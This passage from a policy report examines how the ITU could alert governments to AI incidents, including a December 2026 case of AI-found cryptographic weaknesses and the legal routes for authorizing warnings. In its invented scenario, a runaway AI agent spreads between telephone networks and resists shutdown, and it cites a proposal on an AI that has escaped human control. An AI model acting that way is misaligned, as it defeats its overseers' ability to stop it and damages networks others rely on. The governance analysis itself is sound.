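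The politics were unfavourable too. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The Center also described a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. If the deal lets these two countries, which have most of the leading developers, warn each other directly, they have less need of an ITU channel. The other 192 ITU members would still depend on someone else to warn them.

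### The weaknesses in cryptography

The December case severely tested the idea of sharing threats quickly. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased AI models. They had promptly told the US government, then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the rest of the world waited.

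Here AI systems helped to discover dangerous flaws in mathematics that had always been there. An official who took "AI incident" to mean an AI system doing damage might conclude that there had been no incident. Much would therefore depend on Bengio's common definition.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What ITU rules would have allowed (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Before December | Two companies find weaknesses and tell the US government | Nothing in practice, unless one of them told the ITU |
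| By 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency learns of the discovery through classified channels | Nothing, because Britain was not free to pass it on |
| 2 December | Three US agencies publish a warning | A notice citing the US agencies, or a relay at their request |
| 3 December | The British agency confirms the discovery in public | An updated notice citing both countries |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves | A notice naming the companies, with their statement as the source |

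#### Before the public warning

Before 2 December, only the United States could realistically have told the ITU. The companies had agreed to consult the US government on disclosure, and an ally that receives classified information cannot pass it to the ITU without permission. If American officials had asked the ITU to relay a message, they would effectively have made it public. It would have gone to 194 governments, some of which run intelligence services that want to read other people's encrypted messages.

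There were still reasons to announce the weaknesses earlier. A remedy already existed, since the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Replacing old encryption takes years, so each month of notice helps, and a government can advise everyone to hurry without revealing what is wrong. But even the news that a flaw exists encourages rivals to look for it, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

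On the public evidence, waiting was defensible because both governments judged there was no immediate threat. It would be much harder to defend if someone had already been using the weaknesses. Either way, ITU staff could not have improved on the decision, because they would have known less than anyone involved in it.

#### After the public warning

On 2 December the US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A notice about this would have been easier to justify than one about Hugging Face, because encryption protects messages while they cross telecommunication networks.

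It would also have spread some confusion. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the new standards, and the American warning did not make clear whether it was connected to that research. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. If ITU staff had sent out a notice on the evening of 2 December, ministries would have asked which systems were affected, and the staff could not have told them.

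On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's earlier research, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He declined to name the affected algorithms. From then on, a notice could have reported in six languages that the weaknesses were real, that the danger was not immediate, and that the earlier research was separate. Two days later, after the companies' statement, staff could have added that the new American standards were unaffected. Publicity at that point would have done little harm, and it might have helped ministries that do not follow the cybersecurity press.

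A warning would have been much harder to write than a notice, because the people who knew the details gave different advice. The US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new encryption. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027. An ITU official who told 194 governments how fast to move would have had to choose between these timelines without knowing what the weaknesses were, whereas a notice could list all three.

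National security would also have given a cautious official a good excuse to say nothing. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". The 2014 version of Resolution 130 keeps the ITU out of how states apply their national security policies. Staff could have replied that telling governments about two public statements does not involve applying any state's policy, but they would have needed some courage to do so while the American and British agencies were refusing to give details.

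The companies published their statement on a Saturday. Unless someone in Geneva was on call, the ITU's version would have gone out on Monday 7 December at the earliest.

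## What would let ITU staff send alerts faster, and how soon could it be adopted?

The Secretary-General could sign an internal procedure for AI alerts by the end of 2026. It would cover relays and notices, and would probably save more time than any change in the law. A firmer right to issue warnings would have to come from the Council, which could act in 2027, or the Plenipotentiary Conference of 2030. Declarations would need a treaty, and an amendment to the Constitution is very unlikely to take effect before 2032.

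The dates in the table count from 7 December 2026, when the report on the runaway network agent reaches Geneva in the invented case.

| Route | Legal basis | Who must agree | Earliest date | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal procedure | Article 11 | The Secretary-General | December 2026 | Relays and notices |
| Standing authorization | Article 10, within the powers delegated to the Council | Majority of the Council, at most 25 states | 31 December 2026 by letter; more likely the 2027 session | Notices; arguably warnings about telecommunication networks |
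| Special arrangement | Article 42 | The states that join | 2027 | Whatever the parties agree, among themselves |
| Agreement with another body | Article 50 and No. 58 | The Council and the other body | 2027, if a suitable body exists | Relays of that body's warnings |
| Plenipotentiary resolution | Article 8 | Majority of delegations voting | Late 2030 | Warnings about telecommunication matters |
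| Constitutional amendment | Article 55 | Two-thirds of accredited delegations with voting rights, then ratification | About 2032 | Warnings and declarations, among the states that ratify |

### An internal procedure

The Secretary-General directs the General Secretariat, so she can tell its staff how to handle an incoming report. An order of two or three pages could name a duty officer for each week, list the evidence needed for a notice, and give the other elected officials one hour to comment on a draft. Under the Convention, the Coordination Committee should try to reach unanimity, and a one-hour attempt would meet that expectation.

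Staff could also prepare notices in all six languages in advance, leaving blanks for the country, the operator and the time. If a message arrived at nine on a Friday evening, the alert might then go out by one in the morning. That allows two hours to confirm that the message was genuine, half an hour to fill in the blanks, an hour for the other officials and half an hour to correct any mistakes.

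*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends tools of this kind. It argues that binding agreement on AI is close to impossible for now, so international organisations should prepare protocols that they can activate "without waiting for consensus between states". For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. The paper's recommendations do not mention the ITU. They also propose such protocols for crises that affect an organisation's own mandate, so the ITU could use one for an attack on telephone networks but hardly for a pathogen.

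An internal order would give the Secretary-General no new power, and the basis for sending a warning would remain as doubtful as it is now. Her successor could cancel the order in a day. The Bureau directors, whom she cannot command, might ignore parts of it.

She would still be wise to report the procedure to the Council. If councillors discussed a written alert procedure and nobody objected, lawyers could cite the procedure as accepted practice. That would be better evidence of acceptance than the Council's silence about the Flame warning.

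### A standing authorization from the Council

The Council came close to issuing a standing authorization in August 2026, when it let the Secretary-General cancel the Doha conference if the danger grew. But that decision concerned one of the ITU's own meetings, and under No. 68 of the ITU Constitution, the Council cannot pass on a power that the Plenipotentiary Conference has not delegated to it.

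Article 10 also makes the Council responsible for coordinating the ITU's work efficiently and controlling its spending (No. 71), which is enough to approve a duty roster and pay for it. Under No. 70, the Council considers broad policy issues so that the ITU can respond to changes in telecommunications, but it must follow the conference's guidelines when it does so. AI agents that run networks are such a change.

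The Council could safely tell the Secretary-General when and how to publish facts, because publishing information is already one of the ITU's tasks. It is less clear whether the Council could authorise her to advise operators. That may depend on the Convention and on whatever delegates decided in Doha.

An authorization that covered the invented case might have these terms:

- **Condition:** a member state reports that an AI system has disrupted public networks in at least two countries, and two unrelated laboratories confirm the cause.
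- **Power:** the Secretary-General may warn all member states and recommend protective measures that both laboratories support.
- **Review:** she reports to the Council within a week.
- **Expiry:** the authority lapses after two years unless the Council renews it.

Adoption would need at most 25 votes. If the chair sent out a ballot on 7 December and allowed 24 days for voting, as in November 2020, the result would be known on 31 December. But governments would want to argue over every condition, which is hard to do in a ballot by letter, so the ordinary session of 2027 is a more realistic target.

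The bargaining could also weaken the authorization. When ICAO's Council revised the rules for its conflict-zone website, it let the state concerned hold up other countries' warnings. A government with an AI industry to protect would probably ask for the same clause, and alerts might then go out more slowly than they would with no authorization.

### An arrangement among willing states

Governments that don't want to wait for the others could use Article 42, which lets them make special arrangements among themselves, but only on matters "which do not concern Member States in general". Under No. 76A, the Secretary-General may act as depositary, the official who keeps the signed text and records who has joined. Five or ten governments could start, and Article 42 doesn't require any ITU body to approve their text.

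The quoted words seem to rule out a global alert. An AI agent that spreads between telephone networks threatens every country, so it is hard to think of a matter of more general concern to member states.

On a narrower reading, the relevant matter is what the parties promise each other. They might agree to staff a contact point at all hours, report intrusions within 24 hours and keep each other's reports confidential. These promises would not burden other countries. The rest of the article somewhat supports this reading, because it restricts arrangements that would interfere with other members' radio services or do technical harm to their other telecommunication services. The drafters seem to have worried more about side effects on countries outside an arrangement than about the importance of its subject.

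The narrower reading works for alerts that circulate among the parties, but not for a warning the ITU sends to all 194 members in its own name, which plainly concerns members in general. Any party could still ask the Secretary-General to relay that party's warning to all members. The rule about technical harm would matter if the parties agreed to act together to disconnect infected networks, because cutting off an operator that carries other countries' traffic could interrupt service in a state that never signed the agreement.

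A government could perhaps authorise an AI developer to take part, because Article 42 extends the same right to recognised operating agencies and to "other agencies duly authorized". The drafters were probably thinking of organisations that run telecommunication equipment, so a developer that only sells access to a model would be a doubtful case.

A depositary has little to do in an emergency. The parties could ask the Secretary-General to keep the contact list and forward messages, but Article 27 forbids her to take instructions from them or any other government. The whole Council also controls the budget that would pay for her staff's time.

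The ITU Constitution sets no timetable for such arrangements. Governments adopted the nuclear notification treaty five months after Chernobyl, so they could conceivably adopt a text by May 2027 if an alarming event happens first. For an attack confined to one region, neighbouring countries could instead make regional arrangements under Article 43.

Such an arrangement would suit The Future Society, an AI governance organisation that wants incident management infrastructure to be "internationally-distributed". Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), a short notice of The Future Society's report, describes six pillars for such a system and calls the existing mechanisms inadequate. A distributed network could use the ITU as one of several ways to reach governments.

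### Leaving the judgement to another body

ITU staff are badly placed to judge what an AI agent will do next. Another organisation could make that judgement, and the ITU could deliver the message. Article 40 already divides the work similarly for epidemics. Networks must give priority to the World Health Organization's most urgent messages, and nobody at the ITU has to assess the disease.

Article 50 provides that the ITU "should cooperate" with international organisations that have related interests. Under No. 58, the Plenipotentiary Conference concludes agreements with them and examines any provisional agreements the Council has made on the ITU's behalf. The Council could therefore approve a provisional agreement in 2027, and the Conference would review it in 2030 and could keep, change or end it.

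Finding a partner would be harder. The UN's scientific panel on AI took 62 days to publish its brief on the Hugging Face breach, and its job is assessment rather than emergency response. The UN's digital technology office is part of the UN itself, and a separate agreement, mentioned in Article 49, governs the UN's relations with the ITU.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formal roles in a crisis. These institutes have agreements with leading developers that give them access other institutions lack. Their network would be a good source of technical judgement, but it is not clearly an "international organization" under Article 50. An institute could still persuade its own government to send a warning through the ITU, which would need no new agreement.

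Jon Truby, a legal scholar, has proposed a more centralised approach in an opinion article for TIME. According to *Dr Jon Truby's TIME Op-Ed*, a summary by the Centre for International Law, NUS, he wants a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and one authorised channel "for communication and containment". He is writing about an AI system that has escaped human control and is more capable than any human team. He also considers how people might negotiate with it and who could speak for humanity, so his channel would do more than send messages to governments.

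The summary does not name an organisation to run the channel. The ITU could perhaps carry messages between governments, though few people would choose it to lead the negotiations. A single channel would prevent contradictory warnings, but governments would need a second one in case the AI system had broken into the first.

### The 2030 conference: a resolution or an amendment

A resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference could settle most of the doubt about warnings. Delegates could instruct the Secretary-General to issue them, authorize the Council to set conditions, and clarify that Resolution 130's exclusion of national security does not prevent technical warnings about AI. The resolution would need more votes for than against, and no parliament would have to ratify it. However, it could not extend the ITU's remit beyond telecommunication matters or, by itself, create treaty duties for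 member states.

An amendment could do both, at least for the states that accepted it. Article 55 sets out the procedure. The dates below are based on the assumption that the conference opens in November 2030.

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Secretary-General at least eight months before the opening, by March 2030.
2. She publishes it at least six months before the opening, by May.
3. Member states may suggest changes to the proposed amendment at any time, including during the conference.
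4. More than half of the accredited delegations must be present when the plenary considers it. At least two-thirds of the accredited delegations with voting rights must approve it.
5. The conference puts all its amendments to the Constitution into one instrument and fixes a date for it to take effect.
6. On that date, the amendments take effect between the states that have already ratified or otherwise accepted them.

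The amendment needs yes votes from two-thirds of the delegations entitled to vote, which is stricter than two-thirds of the votes cast. Pham reported 173 votes in the Secretary-General's re-election, a rough guide to how many delegations might be entitled to vote. With 173 delegations, the amendment would need 116 yes votes, and 58 delegations could defeat it by abstaining or leaving before the vote.

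The single instrument in the fifth step could help or hurt the chances of ratifying the clause on AI emergencies. A government cannot ratify only part of the instrument, so to reject the clause it would have to reject every other constitutional amendment adopted that year. Some governments would accept the clause to get the other amendments, and others might refuse the whole package.

Ratification also takes time. Delegates adopted the present Constitution in 1992, and it took effect on 1 July 1994, at least eighteen months later. An eighteen-month delay after November 2030 would end in May 2032. If the Secretary-General then declared an AI emergency, the duties would not bind a country that had not ratified, even if the runaway agent's developer was based there.

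Amending the Convention may be neater than amending the Constitution, because the Convention lists the Secretary-General's functions and delegates could add sending alerts to them. But the Convention has its own amendment procedure, and the required majority may differ.

New duties for operators might fit better in the International Telecommunication Regulations, where a revision can bind a state that stays silent after signing it. Under Article 54, a state that signs a revision without opposing its provisional application must apply it from the day it takes effect. If the state then gives no answer for 36 months, it counts as having consented. A constitutional amendment, by contrast, does not bind a state that fails to ratify it. But members would first have to agree to reopen the Regulations, which they have argued about for years.

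Just Security, a website on law and policy, argued after the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world could not wait long for ratification and needed a way to bring countries into a new arrangement quickly. One partial remedy is to draft the text in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an amendment on refrigerant gases that governments adopted in 2016, using a draft written years earlier in an effort led by American officials. A government could write an AI amendment now and hold it until a disaster made others willing to adopt it, although the eight-month deadline would apparently apply even at an extraordinary conference.

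Some proposals would need a treaty in any case. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), written by Chinese and foreign experts, calls for mechanisms to suspend hazardous research, restrict funding and halt dangerous deployments across borders. No reading of the ITU's present treaties would let its staff order a laboratory to stop its research. The paper draws lessons from the IAEA on compliance and emergency response and from WHO on early warning. Its comparison of international bodies also includes ICAO and the International Maritime Organization but not the ITU, which its survey of existing work lists as the convener of the AI for Good summit.

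### The case against authorizing warnings in advance

False alarms are the most obvious objection. Suppose the ITU received 200 reports a year, four of which described a real, spreading danger. If staff recognised three of the four and wrongly sent warnings about 5 per cent of the other 196, they would issue about 13 warnings, ten of them false. After that many false alarms, few operators would still disconnect equipment in response to a warning by the end of the year.

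The Council could require two laboratories to agree before each warning. If both had the error rates above and their mistakes were independent, false warnings would fall to about one every two years. But over four years the ITU would warn about only nine of the 16 real dangers, instead of 12, and every warning would wait for the slower laboratory. False warnings would fall by less if both laboratories relied on the same records from the developer, because they could then make the same mistakes.

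A severity threshold set in advance can leave staff with fewer doubtful cases to judge. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. It proposes common criteria, triggers and thresholds, while leaving each government free to choose its response. The abstract gives the ITU no role, but ITU staff could use the criteria.

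Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that thresholds work only if everyone knows what counts as an incident and who has which data at each stage. This is a serious problem for the ITU because only the developer may know that its AI agent has been resisting attempts to shut it down, whereas telephone companies can see that their exchanges have failed. A threshold based on network damage is therefore much easier for ITU staff to apply, but the first networks will already have been damaged when the warning goes out.

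A warning can also reveal a vulnerability before operators have fixed it. A message sent to 194 governments will not stay secret for long, even if it is circulated confidentially, which is the usual precaution. Staff could instead send the technical details only to the countries under attack and give the others advice on protecting themselves.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or aggregated reports where companies fear that reporting would help their competitors. These would hide victims' names and show patterns, but an operator still needs to know which software to disconnect. Giving some governments more detail than others would also cause resentment, especially if the better-informed ones were all rich.

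That resentment matters because the ITU cannot force anyone to act on a warning. Wilkinson and colleagues found that authority tends to concentrate in a crisis, and that responses fragment or stall when others contest that authority. A government that never agreed to let the Secretary-General issue warnings could tell its operators to ignore them. The same paper recommends that emergency powers within a country have predefined triggers, outside scrutiny, judicial limits and transparency.

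The ITU could copy some of this. A month after each warning, the Secretary-General could publish what she had known, whom she had consulted and whether she had been right, and the Council could withdraw the authority if dissatisfied. Judicial limits would be harder to provide. Article 56 lets member states settle disputes with each other about the treaties, including by arbitration, but it gives neither states nor companies a way to challenge the Secretary-General. A developer that lost customers because of a mistaken warning might get only a correction.

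These replies are good enough for warnings about attacks on networks, where operators can confirm the damage and engineers can usually say what would limit it. A day's delay in these warnings could do more harm than an occasional mistake. The replies are much weaker for predictions about what an AI system will do next, because two laboratories might disagree for good reasons and a later review might not settle who was right.

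Asking the Council for authority carries a risk because the Secretary-General can probably already publish notices without it. If the Council refused, her critics would cite the refusal every time she published one. She could reduce this risk by requesting authority only for warnings and stating in the request that notices are already part of the ITU's work.
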